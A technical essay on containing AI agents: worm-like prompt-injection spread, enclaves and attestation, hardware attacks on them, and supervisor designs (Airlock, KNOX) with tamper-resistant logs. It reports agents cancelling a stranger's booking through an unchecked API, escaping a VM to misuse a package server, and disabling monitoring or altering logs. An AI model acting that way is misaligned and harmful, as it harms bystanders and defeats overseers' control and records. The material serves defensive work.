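Whether a worm would spread depends on how many agents read each message and how many of them obey it. If a hijacked agent can reach *n* others, and each has a chance *p* of being taken over and passing the message on, the worm grows when *n* × *p* is greater than 1. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a benchmark of injected instructions succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and about 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's replies. If those rates applied to a worm, a hijacked agent would have to reach more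 than 1,000 others for the worm to grow if it sent each a single message, but only about 20 if it could make 100 adaptive attempts on each. The benchmark doesn't measure self-spreading messages, and other models may resist less, so these figures only illustrate how much repeated attempts could affect a worm's growth.

The main weakness in Green's comparison is that the agents in both incidents had reasons to cooperate. Many of OpenAI's agents were stuck on impossible tasks, and the notes offered help. AISI's agents were working on the same challenge. An assistant sorting someone's email has less reason to follow a stranger's message. Green notes that OpenAI researchers have shown that models will pass on self-replicating instructions, but that nobody has yet seen such an attack outside a test. A worm is therefore plausible, but the two incidents don't show that one would spread among ordinary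 users' agents.

A builder can largely remove the channel that package servers create between agents, for example by giving them no shared storage that any agent can change. Read-only permissions may not be enough, because a server that fetches packages on demand adds an entry to its cache when an agent requests something new, and other agents may see that entry. The operator can instead fill the cache before the run and then freeze it.

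Separate caches also work. If 1,000 agents each need 2 GB of packages, full copies take up 2 TB, but the agents can share one frozen copy and keep their own additions in private layers.

With one-way transfer, packages and tasks go into each sandbox and results go out to a reviewer, but no agent's output becomes another agent's input. This also prevents agents from helping one another with legitimate work. The separation ends once someone merges a result into a shared repository that other agents read.

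These replies don't suit email or chat, which are useful because people share them. Perot and Chen connected their three gVisor sandboxes through a shared chat server so that the agents could talk to each other. gVisor still limits what a hijacked agent can do to the host, but a message from one agent can influence the other two. The builder of such a system can reduce *n* by limiting how many messages an agent may send. A separate agent without the right to send messages can also read strangers' text and pass on only specific facts, such as a date or an amount. Anthropic warns that this can backfire if the main agent trusts the facts more than the text they came from.

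### Reaching a service and being allowed to act

CoSAI recounts, from an Australian news report, that in August 2026 a personal assistant based on Claude cancelled a stranger's reservation without being asked while trying to book a gym class for its user. According to its log, the booking system had no authorisation checks on cancelling other people's reservations, and the assistant had tried this on the person at the top of the waiting list.

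The assistant had permission to use the booking system, so it didn't escape from anything. CoSAI concludes that no isolation boundary would have stopped it. Once a sandbox lets an agent reach a service, authorisation determines what the agent may do there and whose property it may affect. The gym's server should have refused the request, since any customer could have exploited the same flaw.

CoSAI recommends that permission for each action specify the person the agent acts for, the action, the resource and the conditions. For example, the agent would hold a token, called a capability, that lets it cancel booking 4417 on Ana's behalf before Friday, rather than one that lets it cancel bookings in general.

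Few outside services issue such narrow tokens. The supervisor can partly compensate by looking up Ana's bookings and blocking cancellations of any others. This requires custom code for each service, the kind of code that failed in Anthropic's approved-domain case. It is probably worth writing for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions.

The same limits must apply when one agent delegates work to another. If the invoicing agent asks a helper to summarise bug reports and the helper inherits the full Git token, it can push code even if it is perfectly sandboxed. Under CoSAI's rule, delegated authority must never exceed the delegating agent's own and should cover only the delegated task. The helper therefore gets permission only to read the bug reports. If the Git server can't issue a token that narrow, the rule is to refuse the delegation, and the supervisor can fetch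 the reports and give the helper the text.

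## What hardware enclaves protect, and what they leave open

The boundaries described so far leave whoever runs the host in full control. That person can copy a microVM's disk image, or pause the microVM and read its memory. This is fine for a company running an invoicing agent on its own machines, but not for a model owner who rents servers or a hospital that wants to send patient records to that model. Enclaves are meant for these cases. They hide a program's memory from the host, and vendors sell the technique as confidential computing.

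### How an enclave works

The processor protects an enclave's memory by checking each access and encrypting data that leaves the chip. AMD's SEV-SNP, for example, keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory (usually a 4 KB block), and the processor stops the hypervisor from writing to a protected machine's pages. The encryption uses a key that the host never receives, and it protects the data if someone taps or removes the memory modules outside the chip.

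Guarded memory doesn't help if the host, which loads the program, loads a version that leaks everything. But the host can't hide that it did so, because the hardware computes a hash of the contents during loading. This hash, called the enclave's measurement, is a short number that changes if even one byte of the contents changes.

A confidential VM starts in stages, and each stage should measure the next one before running it. In simplified form, with `H` for the hash function and `||` for joining two values end to end:

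```
m1 = H(firmware)
m2 = H(m1 || H(kernel))
m3 = H(m2 || H(server program))
```

A change to the kernel changes `m2` and therefore `m3`, and no later stage can undo the change. If a customer checks only `m1`, the host can swap the server program on the disk and the check will still succeed. A builder should test for this gap by changing one byte of the program and confirming that the check fails.

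The hardware then signs a report that contains the measurement, the version of its own firmware and whether debugging is on. The enclave can add a small piece of its own data. Anyone can verify the signature with certificates from the chip's manufacturer. This signed report makes remote attestation possible.

### Giving a model server the key to its weights

Suppose a model owner rents a server from an operator, and a hospital will send prompts to the model. The steps below combine the designs in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*.

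1. *Preparation.* The three parties inspect the source code of a loader, a program that decrypts a model and runs it but contains no secrets itself. They build it and record its expected measurement, R. The model owner encrypts the weights with a key, K, and uploads them to the operator's storage. K goes to a key server, with a rule to release it only to an enclave whose measurement is R.
2. *Start.* The operator starts the loader in a confidential VM, and the processor measures it.
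3. *Report.* The loader creates a pair of keys, one private and one public. It gets a signed report containing the measurement, the public key and a random number from the key server, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The GPU produces its own report.
4. *Check.* The key server checks the signatures and firmware versions, makes sure that debugging is off, and compares the measurement with R.
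5. *Release.* If everything matches, the key server encrypts K with the loader's public key and sends it. The loader recovers K and decrypts the weights.
6. *Use.* The hospital checks a report for itself, then encrypts its prompt so that only the enclave can read it.

| After step | Enclave | Operator | Model owner | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doesn't exist yet | Loader code, encrypted weights | Weights, K and R | Loader code and R |
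| 2 | Loader code, no secrets | That the loader is running | Nothing about this server | Nothing about this server |
| 3 | Its private key | The report, which isn't secret | The report | Nothing new |
| 4 | Nothing new | That the key server has received a request | That the right loader is running on a genuine chip | Nothing new |
| 5 | K and the readable weights | An encrypted copy of K that it can't open | That this enclave has K | Nothing new |
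| 6 | The prompt and the reply | Size and timing of encrypted traffic | Nothing about the prompt | That the right loader is running, and the reply |

If the operator alters the loader so that it saves the weights to disk, the measurement is no longer R and the key server doesn't release the key. If the operator puts a different public key into the report, the signature no longer matches. The operator can still block the messages or switch the server off, and NVIDIA lists such interruptions among the risks its design doesn't cover.

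The rule on the key server can be easier to attack than the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a model owner who keeps the key in a cloud provider's key service. An intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account can edit the rule and ask for the weights to be decrypted, without attacking the enclave. The owner can run its own key server, but then has to secure it and get the attestation checks right. The key can also be kept inside the enclave, though this is harder to build. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels for model weights as effectively requiring this arrangement.

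They also recommend logging every use of the key and, for very dangerous models, keeping the key server offline until someone needs it. When developers find a flaw in the loader, they have to remove the flawed version's measurement from the rule. Otherwise an intruder can start that version, which still passes attestation, and exploit it after it has received K.

### Process enclaves and confidential VMs

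Intel's SGX puts part of a single process in an enclave. AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and Arm CCA each protect a whole virtual machine.

| Technology | What it encloses | What its owner must trust besides the processor | Work for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one process | The code inside the enclave | Split or adapt the program, or add a compatibility layer |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | AMD's security processor and its firmware, the guest kernel and everything else in the guest | Usually little |
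| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | The TDX module (Intel's trusted firmware), the guest kernel and everything else in the guest | Usually little |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine, which Arm calls a realm | Arm's realm management firmware, the guest kernel and everything else in the guest | Usually little |

SGX can have by far the smallest trusted computing base, but it is awkward to use. Code in an SGX enclave can't make system calls itself, so it has to pass each request to the untrusted part of the process and treat the answer as potentially hostile. A compatibility layer can do this for an existing program, but it puts a lot more code inside the enclave.

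A confidential VM runs ordinary software, so its trusted computing base includes a complete guest kernel. Bugs in that kernel can expose the weights, whereas a microVM used as a sandbox can have a guest kernel full of bugs without endangering the host. NVIDIA's reference design reduces the risk to the weights by using a very small guest operating system. The design wraps each group of containers in a lightweight confidential VM, so developers don't have to rewrite their applications.

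The technologies also sign their attestation reports differently. According to *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026), TDX relies on a central attestation key that Intel manages, while AMD's security processor signs with a key specific to each chip. In both cases, the customer has to trust the manufacturer.

Amazon's Nitro Enclaves protect a program from the customer's own administrators, but Amazon's hypervisor enforces the separation, so the customer still has to trust Amazon.

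### Extending the enclave to a GPU

Large models usually run on GPUs, so the protection has to extend to them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to connect a GPU to an enclave.

With native support, the accelerator has enclave features of its own. It keeps the host out of its memory, disables debugging during the computation and signs its own attestation report. In one version of this design, only the accelerator can decrypt the data, and programs on the host pass it along encrypted. In the other, an enclave on the CPU decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the accelerator, so both the enclave and the accelerator have to be trustworthy.

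Accelerators without such features can be connected to an enclave through bridging instead. Either the CPU or hypervisor ensures that only the enclave can use the device, or the whole virtual machine counts as the enclave and the device is attached to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider bridging "not airtight" because the data travels from CPU to GPU unencrypted. Bridging also requires other protections on the accelerator, such as isolated memory and disabled debugging.

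NVIDIA's confidential mode is native GPU support for confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how it works with Intel TDX. The system encrypts data and commands sent from the CPU to the GPU, and traffic between GPUs. Data passes through a staging area in ordinary memory, where only encryption protects it. Intel and AMD have developed ways for a device to use a confidential VM's memory directly, but *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's confidential GPUs don't support them yet.

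### What it costs in speed

Published figures for the throughput lost in confidential inference vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) reports a modest loss on NVIDIA's H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a larger one on the same type of GPU in Google's cloud. The table lists that loss as 15% and 17% of normal throughput for the two models tested. The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the lost throughput by the confidential throughput instead.

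| Study | Setup | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek | H100, running a model | 4–8% less throughput, shrinking with larger batches and inputs |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, running a model at a fixed request rate | 15–17% less throughput, 22–28% longer wait for the first token |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, running a model with tuned software | About 1–3% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, running a model with standard software | 30–40% penalty |
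| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training a model | 10–13% penalty |

Confidential mode slows communication, while the GPU itself calculates about as fast as before. Asad and Grunseid found that each piece of work the CPU submitted to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. A simulated step of text generation, which needs about 181 submissions, went from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they recorded the whole step in advance so that the CPU could submit it all at once, it took 2.59 milliseconds in confidential mode and 2.50 without it, a difference of 4%. Recording the step doesn't remove the time spent encrypting traffic between GPUs, which is why confidential mode still slows training considerably.

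The results of Wang and colleagues imply that a service needing 100 GPUs without protection would need roughly 120 with it, and the tuned results imply 101 to 103. The larger of their two models also reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests with protection, compared with about 40 without it, so a test under light load would underestimate the overhead.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low figures, and they didn't measure how long start-up and attestation take. But their explanation is specific enough for others to check, and they also published the bad results for standard software. Wang and colleagues didn't trace what took up the time in their tests, so we don't know how much tuning would have helped. A team planning a service should measure its own software and treat 1–3% as a target.

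### No limit on what the code does

An enclave keeps the host out, but it doesn't restrict what the code inside sends through its own connections. That is the main limitation for containing an AI component, and the earlier example of the agent with the mail password illustrates it.

Code in an SGX enclave can read and change the ordinary memory of the process around it, but the rest of the process can't read the enclave's memory. If an untrusted tool ran in an enclave inside the agent loop's process, it could therefore read the loop's keys, while the loop couldn't inspect the tool.

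A confidential VM is still a virtual machine, so the hypervisor can limit its disk, network and running time as usual, without help from the enclave features. NVIDIA points out that operators need protection from customers' programs because they can't assume those programs are harmless.

Enclaves also interfere with some controls. An egress proxy can check the account or content of a request only if it decrypts the traffic. If the operator runs that proxy, they can see the data that the enclave was supposed to hide. An outside proxy can still restrict destinations without decrypting the traffic, but Anthropic's approved-domain case showed how little that may achieve. Checking content requires a program that the enclave's owner trusts, so the check usually has to run inside an enclave too.

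The protections in an enclave also limit monitoring. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list disabled breakpoints, traces and counters as a defining property of an enclave, because an attacker on the host could use these tools to read secrets. Disabling them also prevents a security team on the host from using them to investigate a misbehaving agent. NVIDIA's GPUs turn off detailed profiling in confidential mode, and Asad and Grunseid had to enable debugging to time individual submissions.

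The operator can still see that the enclave is busy, which addresses it contacts and how much data it sends, and can shut it down. But this information may not reveal what the code inside is doing. METR could reconstruct the July break-in at Hugging Face partly because OpenAI had records of what its agents did. When an agent runs in someone else's enclave, the operator has such records only if the code inside produces them.

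AI companies that sell confidential inference face this problem with their own customers. In November 2026, OpenAI began a closed test of Private Inference, which processes companies' prompts in protected hardware. The package also includes Private Safety Processing, which checks requests for signs of misuse without OpenAI keeping the customer's data. Such a check can preserve some oversight, but it finds only what it was designed to detect. Investigators who later want to know what else happened may have no stored prompts to review.

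### What attestation doesn't show

Attestation shows that a particular program started on a genuine chip, but not that the program is free of bugs. If the loader has a flaw in the code that reads prompts, a malicious prompt may take it over and extract the weights. The attack happens after the measurement, so the report still shows the original measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend leaving out every library and network port that the enclave doesn't need.

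The measurement is also meaningless unless the parties know what the program does, so they all need to inspect its source code and have evidence that the running program was built from it. If the model owner builds the loader alone, the hospital can't rule out an extra function that copies prompts. With a reproducible build, every party that compiles the source code gets an identical file and can compute R from it. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the AI company Cohere plans to publish all the software behind its confidential service so that auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data.

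An attestation report may not identify the model. The loader in the worked example can run many different models, and the weights arrive after the processor has measured the loader. The hospital therefore knows that the right loader is running, but not whether the model owner has switched to a cheaper model. The loader can fix this by hashing the weights and including the hash in the report.

Even then, the hash doesn't show how the model behaves, so a model with a hidden tendency to sabotage code would still have a valid hash. The word "attestation" can mislead here, because some people use it much more broadly. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* defines it as technical assurances about properties such as a model's performance, fairness and robustness, but a hardware report contains no such assurances.

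Attestation also does not reliably show which machine is at the other end of a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on protocols that combine attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could let a client verify a legitimate server and then receive the client's data on a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected several products, including the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

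### Attacks through the memory modules

Attackers with physical access to a server can compromise its enclaves, as researchers showed in autumn 2025 with three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. The attacks disproved a vendor's claim, which RAND's page also repeats, that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". All three used a small device between the processor and a memory module. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with older DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail worked on current servers with DDR5. The equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

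*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way servers encrypt enclave memory. Writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result, so someone watching the memory traffic can recognise repeated values and sometimes work out secrets from them. Early SGX on ordinary PCs resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption with every write. But it offered only about 128 MB of protected memory at first, while a 7-billion-parameter model's weights take up about 14 GB at two bytes each. Manufacturers gave up some protection to make enclaves large enough for servers.

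The most serious result was the theft of attestation keys. TEE.fail extracted these keys from fully updated machines and used them to run unprotected AI programs that appeared to be running in NVIDIA's confidential mode. In the worked example, someone with a stolen key could sign a report that contains R and send it from an ordinary computer. The report would pass the key server's checks, and the server would release K. The server's log would show a normal release, so the model owner might never notice.

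In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed another attack on DDR5 servers in *DDRop*. The attack uses a device with $159 worth of parts and exploits a different gap, which is that the processor can't tell whether encrypted data from memory is current. If a newer write silently fails, the processor accepts the old data. On Intel TDX, the researchers could forge the measurement of a virtual machine they controlled, so that it passed attestation as a trusted one. Intel had recommended an optional integrity mode as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but the researchers say it doesn't prevent this forgery. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD's technology is more limited and that no simple software patch is possible.

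### Whether physical access is out of scope

The manufacturers don't dispute these results, but reply that their products were never meant to withstand physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that, for this reason, the company plans no countermeasures to TEE.fail. Intel says it described the limits of its memory encryption in a 2021 publication, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps to that position. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Arm gave the same answer about Battering RAM. Intel and AMD repeated it for DDRop.

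Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues make a similar point. Vendors promise protection even from the cloud provider, whose technicians can open the servers. Someone could also tamper with a server during delivery, or a government could demand access to it.

Today's server enclaves protect well against remote intruders and against administrators who work only through software, but poorly against a dishonest operator with physical access to the machine. Manufacturers documented this limit, and attackers who need to visit the machine are much rarer than those who can work remotely. But a customer who buys an enclave because it doesn't trust the operator can't accept an exception for people with access to the building.

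Protection against physical attacks matters most for the most valuable models. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary, RAND's two highest security levels require enclaves to provide it. Manufacturers say their enclaves don't, so it has to come from guards, cameras and locked racks.

Remote attacks have sometimes succeeded too, and the manufacturers can't call them out of scope. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a flaw, disclosed in April 2026, that let a malicious host skip part of the protection's set-up while the processor reported success. Exploiting it needed no physical access, and AMD released firmware updates. In September, *Mior* (2026) presented a second software-only attack on the same part of the chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) uses software to extract the secret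 behind the attestation keys on one generation of AMD processors. Someone with that secret could presumably sign a report claiming that old firmware is up to date.

A model owner can reduce these risks by having the key server refuse chips with outdated firmware and processor generations whose secrets researchers have extracted. The server should also accept only particular machines, instead of any genuine chip, because a key stolen from one server in an unguarded office could otherwise unlock weights meant for a secure data centre. Intel says that operators can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold for them. *TEE Anchor* notes that well-guarded data centres are harder to attack physically. But the model owner then has to trust the operator to guard the building, and the reason for using an enclave was to avoid trusting the operator.

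## Using enclaves to confine an agent

An enclave around an agent hides it from the host's monitoring and doesn't limit what it sends out. Both problems are easier to manage if an enclave also protects the supervisor. Neither the agent nor the host can then tamper with the supervisor, which can restrict and record what the agent does. Researchers had combined sandboxes with enclaves years earlier, for programs much simpler than agents.

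### Ryoan's two-way sandbox

*Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) considers a customer who sends health data to an analysis service. The customer trusts neither the service's code nor the cloud provider that runs it, and the service and the provider may work together to steal the data. This is Lampson's confinement problem with a hostile operating system added. An ordinary enclave prevents the cloud provider from reading the data inside it, but the service's code also runs inside the enclave and can leak the data.

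Ryoan puts a sandbox inside an Intel SGX enclave and loads a service's code into the sandbox. The sandbox is based on Google's Native Client, which uses software fault isolation and checks the machine code before running it. Without the sandbox, the code could write secrets into the unprotected memory of its process, where the operating system can read them.

System calls can leak data too. If the code could read files while it processed a health record, it could make three reads for one diagnosis and four for another, and the operating system could count them. Ryoan therefore cuts the code off from the operating system once the data arrives, and provides files and temporary storage from the enclave's own memory. It also pads or cuts every output to a length that depends only on the length of the input. A spam filter's output, for example, is as long as the email plus a fixed space for the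 score. After each request, Ryoan erases everything the code derived from the data.

The code can still leak information through its running time. If it may finish only at one of eight preset times, it can leak three bits per request, because three bits distinguish eight cases. A single fixed running time would stop this leak, but the prototype doesn't enforce one. Hunt and colleagues also don't address leaks through shared hardware such as processor caches.

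These rules would suit a tool that extracts totals from confidential invoices, but not an agent loop, which has to query the model for a next step, fetch a page and query the model again while holding private data.

### OpenShell and its supervisor

An agent that must communicate with the outside while it works needs a supervisor to check each request. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, includes one. According to NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, users set policies and credentials through a control service called the gateway. The supervisor then starts the agent as a restricted process, checks its network traffic and inserts credentials into approved requests.

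In that arrangement, the supervisor runs inside the sandbox with the agent. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that separates them, for instance into two containers. A small program called the broker stays with the agent, intercepts its network calls and forwards them to the supervisor. The sandbox has no other network connection.

NVIDIA says OpenShell enforces its policy outside the agent process, where the model's output can't influence it. But if the agent and the supervisor run in containers on the same machine, a kernel bug may give the agent control of the supervisor, its credentials and its logs.

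### Airlock's two virtual machines

Airlock, a design from researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft, uses Arm CCA to run the agent and its supervisor in separate confidential VMs. The first VM also holds the agent's tools and the broker, and the second holds the gateway, the policies and the real credentials. Putting the agent and supervisor in one confidential VM would keep the host out, but a kernel bug would still expose the supervisor to the agent. The design assumes that the agent is hostile and has already taken over its own VM's kernel, and that the host may be helping it.

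The agent's VM can exchange data only through a file device and a socket device, which carries messages between programs. The programs that serve both devices run in the supervisor's VM instead of on the host. The two VMs pass data through a block of memory (32 MB in the prototype) that the host can't read.

The researchers modified Arm's realm management firmware to enforce this arrangement. At start-up, each VM submits a policy that identifies the other by its measurement. The firmware checks that the policies agree, gives only these two VMs access to the shared block, and stops the agent's VM from sharing any memory with the host. Nobody can change the policies afterwards, so an agent that controls its own kernel can't open a new connection by altering them. The firmware also signals each VM when the other has sent data, and the host can't forge these signals.

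The file device checks every file request from the agent's VM, whichever program made it. OpenShell's usual Landlock rules still apply inside that VM, but an agent that controls the VM's kernel can switch them off. The file device's check runs in the supervisor's VM, so it continues to work. The device also follows symbolic links itself and refuses any that lead out of the shared folder.

Airlock reduces covert channels to the host but doesn't close them all. The agent's VM still has to go through the host to read its devices' settings, for example, and a hostile agent could use the values or timing of these requests to send data to a hostile host.

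Airlock also protects the supervisor from the host better than it protects the host from the agent. If the agent found a flaw in the host software that still handles its requests, it could presumably use any files and network connections the host has. If an agent reaches the network by some other route, Airlock's only guarantee is that the agent won't have the user's credentials.

### One web request

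Suppose the invoicing agent is running overnight and needs to fetch a bug report from the company's Git server.

1. The agent tries to connect to the server. The broker intercepts the call and sends it to the socket device.
2. The device's driver puts the message in the shared memory, and the firmware signals the supervisor's VM.
3. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request against the network policy, and refuses anything the policy doesn't allow.
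4. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor's VM sends a record of the new connection to Azure Confidential Ledger, an outside log to which clients can only add entries. It waits for a signed receipt.
5. The supervisor opens the connection through its own network card. The agent has only a fake access token, which the supervisor replaces with the real one.
6. The server's reply goes back to the agent through the shared memory.

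An agent that controls its kernel can stop the broker and write its own messages to the socket device. This gives it no extra access, because the supervisor treats every message as an untrusted request and applies the same policy.

The agent may still see the real token if the server repeats the request's headers in its reply. Tracekit Box removes the token from replies to prevent this, while Abdollahi and colleagues suggest using credentials that are useless to anyone who copies them.

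Permitted services remain the larger weakness. Airlock would keep enforcing its network policy even if an agent took over the VM it runs in, as one did in OpenAI's July incident. But if the policy listed the package server that the agent then used, Airlock would let those requests through. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude the misuse of permitted services from their guarantees.

### Records that survive a break-in

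Some agents have disabled monitoring or altered logs to hide what they did, according to audits that Abdollahi and colleagues mention. Airlock's log therefore records the policies in force, the decisions about files, the connections the agent requested, and the connections and DNS lookups that actually left the supervisor's VM.

Airlock numbers the records and links them in a hash chain, much like the one that measures a confidential VM's start-up. Deleting or editing a record therefore changes every later hash. But an intruder who controls the whole log can recalculate the hashes, so a copy of the latest one has to be kept where the intruder can't alter it.

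Airlock keeps that copy in the outside ledger. By default, it sends the latest chain value and the records every two seconds. An intruder who later takes over the supervisor's VM can add false records but can't change the ones already in the ledger. Records from the last few seconds may be lost if they concern file access, unencrypted web requests or DNS lookups. New HTTPS connections wait for a receipt, so each is recorded before it opens. If nothing happens for ten seconds, Airlock adds an entry to the log so that a reader can tell an idle agent from a broken log.

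The supervisor's VM writes to the ledger with its own key and includes that key's certificate in its attestation report. A reader of the ledger can therefore check which software wrote the records and which policy it was enforcing. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that a booking website could use this to verify that a request came from a properly confined agent.

The log is less useful for finding out what the agent sent, because it records where a connection went but not the content. Uploading a stolen file to an approved server might look like any other visit to that server. Each ledger entry also holds only 8 KB of records. When a large burst of activity exceeds that limit, the ledger keeps only a count and a hash of the remaining records, so an intruder who deletes the local copies can still destroy the details.

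### How fast the prototype runs

No Arm CCA processor was on sale, so Abdollahi and colleagues used an emulator to check that Airlock worked and measured its speed on a small development board that imitates the protection in software. The socket figures compare Airlock with two programs in the same VM.

| Measurement | Comparison | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Signal to the other VM and back, median | 38.5 microseconds (through the host) | 9.9 microseconds |
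| 64-byte message and reply, median | 35.3 microseconds | 30.9 microseconds |
| 256 KB message and reply, median | 171.8 microseconds | 374.5 microseconds |
| Data rate through sockets | Two programs in one VM | 51–70% lower |
| Most file operations | Direct access to the disk | At most 14% slower |
| Small writes that must reach the disk at once | Direct access to the disk | 35% lower data rate, 2.5 times the wait |
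| Average agent task | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds, or 95.0 with the outside ledger |

The abstract's claim that file performance drops by less than 15% does not cover writes that must reach the disk immediately. Databases often write this way, so the invoicing agent's tests could slow down by more than 15%.

The average for agent tasks comes from 12 tasks, each run six times. Work on the local machine took a third longer with Airlock, but the agent spent over 70% of its time waiting for the model, so the whole task took only 7% longer. The outside ledger added about 259 milliseconds to each new HTTPS connection. The average task opened 14.6 of these connections, which added 3.8 seconds. With the ledger, Airlock's overhead is about 11%.

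Small differences between these averages don't mean much, because the agent took different steps in different runs. Disk-heavy tasks even finished 4% faster with Airlock. The researchers also didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct.

The tests show that the overhead is likely to be tolerable, but they can't establish that the isolation works, because the board lacks the hardware checks that Arm CCA depends on. The case for Airlock's security is based on argument rather than on attempts to break the system.

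### KNOX's record for regulators

The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up "regulatory sandboxes", programmes in which companies test AI systems under supervision before selling them. The Act doesn't specify what technology the sandboxes should use. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) proposes using enclaves so that a company can show several regulators what its agent did without revealing the model's weights. The prototype runs the agent in an Intel TDX confidential VM and its models on an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode.

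KNOX divides the agent into a planner and an executor. The planner receives only the user's request and writes a policy manifest before the executor reads anything from outside. The manifest lists the exact tool calls in order, the system calls and folders those tools need, the laws that apply, and the conditions for stopping. Before each tool call runs, a program called the attested reference monitor compares it with the manifest.

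Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise `report.csv` and email the summary to an auditor. The manifest lists a terminal command followed by an email to `auditor@acme.com`. If the file contains a hidden instruction to send the email elsewhere, the executor may propose a call with a different address. The hash of that call doesn't match the one in the manifest, so the monitor blocks it and records the attempt.

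An exact match works only if the planner can predict every call, so an agent that responds sensibly to an unexpected error will also get blocked. Duddu and colleagues accept this because regulators can use the share of blocked actions to decide whether the agent is ready for release. A company that wants its agent to finish the job would probably find KNOX too rigid. If the manifest fixes only the recipient, as in the published example, a hidden instruction could still change the text of the email.

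#### A language model as judge

Whether a disclosure is legal depends on its context, so a hash isn't enough to check it. A hospital may be allowed to send a patient's lab results to an insurer for payment, for example, but not to a marketing company. For this check, KNOX reduces each disclosure to five facts: the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the basis for sending it. A language model then compares these facts with the EU's privacy regulation (GDPR) or the US health privacy law (HIPAA) to decide whether the disclosure complies.

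Duddu and colleagues tested three executor models on 150 examples, half of them illegal. The judge was Qwen3.5-9B each time.

| Executor model | Illegal disclosures blocked | Legal disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

When Gemma was the judge, almost one in five illegal disclosures got through. The attestation can prove which model judged the action and what it output, but not that the judgment was right. A regulator would have to test the model's accuracy separately, and the legal status of real disclosures is often less clear than in examples that differ only in the recipient and the patient's consent.

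The monitor's other checks blocked every forbidden tool call in the tests, which was almost guaranteed because the checks compare hashes and the tools only returned placeholder replies. A more informative test covered 100 forbidden system calls, including some made from inside a running tool, where the monitor can't observe them. The monitor alone stopped 74. When seccomp and Landlock also enforced limits from the manifest, KNOX stopped all 100.

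#### What the record proves

KNOX also stores its actions and decisions in a hash chain. At the end of a run, the hardware signs a report containing the chain's final value, which lets regulators check the whole record without trusting one another. Building and signing the record added less than 1% to the running time in every test, including about 4 milliseconds for the hardware's signature. This overhead excludes the slowdown from confidential mode and the time the judge takes to decide.

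Duddu and colleagues argue that regulators could use the record to confirm that the kernel blocked all network access. But they acknowledge that the hardware's report doesn't show whether KNOX installed the seccomp and Landlock limits. The hardware measures the VM's kernel at start-up, before KNOX sets these limits for each user's request. If a bug left them out, the manifest would still list the right restrictions. The researchers suggest adding the installed limits to the measurement but haven't done so yet.

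The timing of the signature also affects how much of the record survives a crash. If the VM crashes halfway through a run, KNOX loses the unfinished record, whereas Airlock would already have sent most of it to the ledger.

### What each design assumes to be hostile

Airlock and KNOX both run a supervisor inside a confidential VM, but only Airlock puts a hardware boundary between the supervisor and the agent. In KNOX, the planner, executor and monitor share one VM.

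| | Ryoan | Airlock | KNOX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Keep a customer's data from a service | Keep an agent within its policy | Give regulators reliable evidence |
| Confined code | Hostile | Hostile | Honest model that outside text may mislead |
| Kernel in the agent's VM | No such VM | Hostile | Trusted |
| Host | Hostile | Hostile | Hostile |
| Attackers with physical access | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
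| Software the owner must trust | Ryoan's sandbox | Arm's modified firmware and everything in the supervisor's VM | Intel's and NVIDIA's firmware and the VM's kernel, planner and monitor, plus the judge for legal checks |

KNOX's assumptions cover a prompt injection that makes the executor send an email to the wrong person, but not an executor that exploits a kernel bug. Such an executor could presumably take over the monitor and its signing key, then produce a clean record of a run that broke the rules. Airlock is designed for an agent that takes over the kernel, and it still enforces the policy from the other VM.

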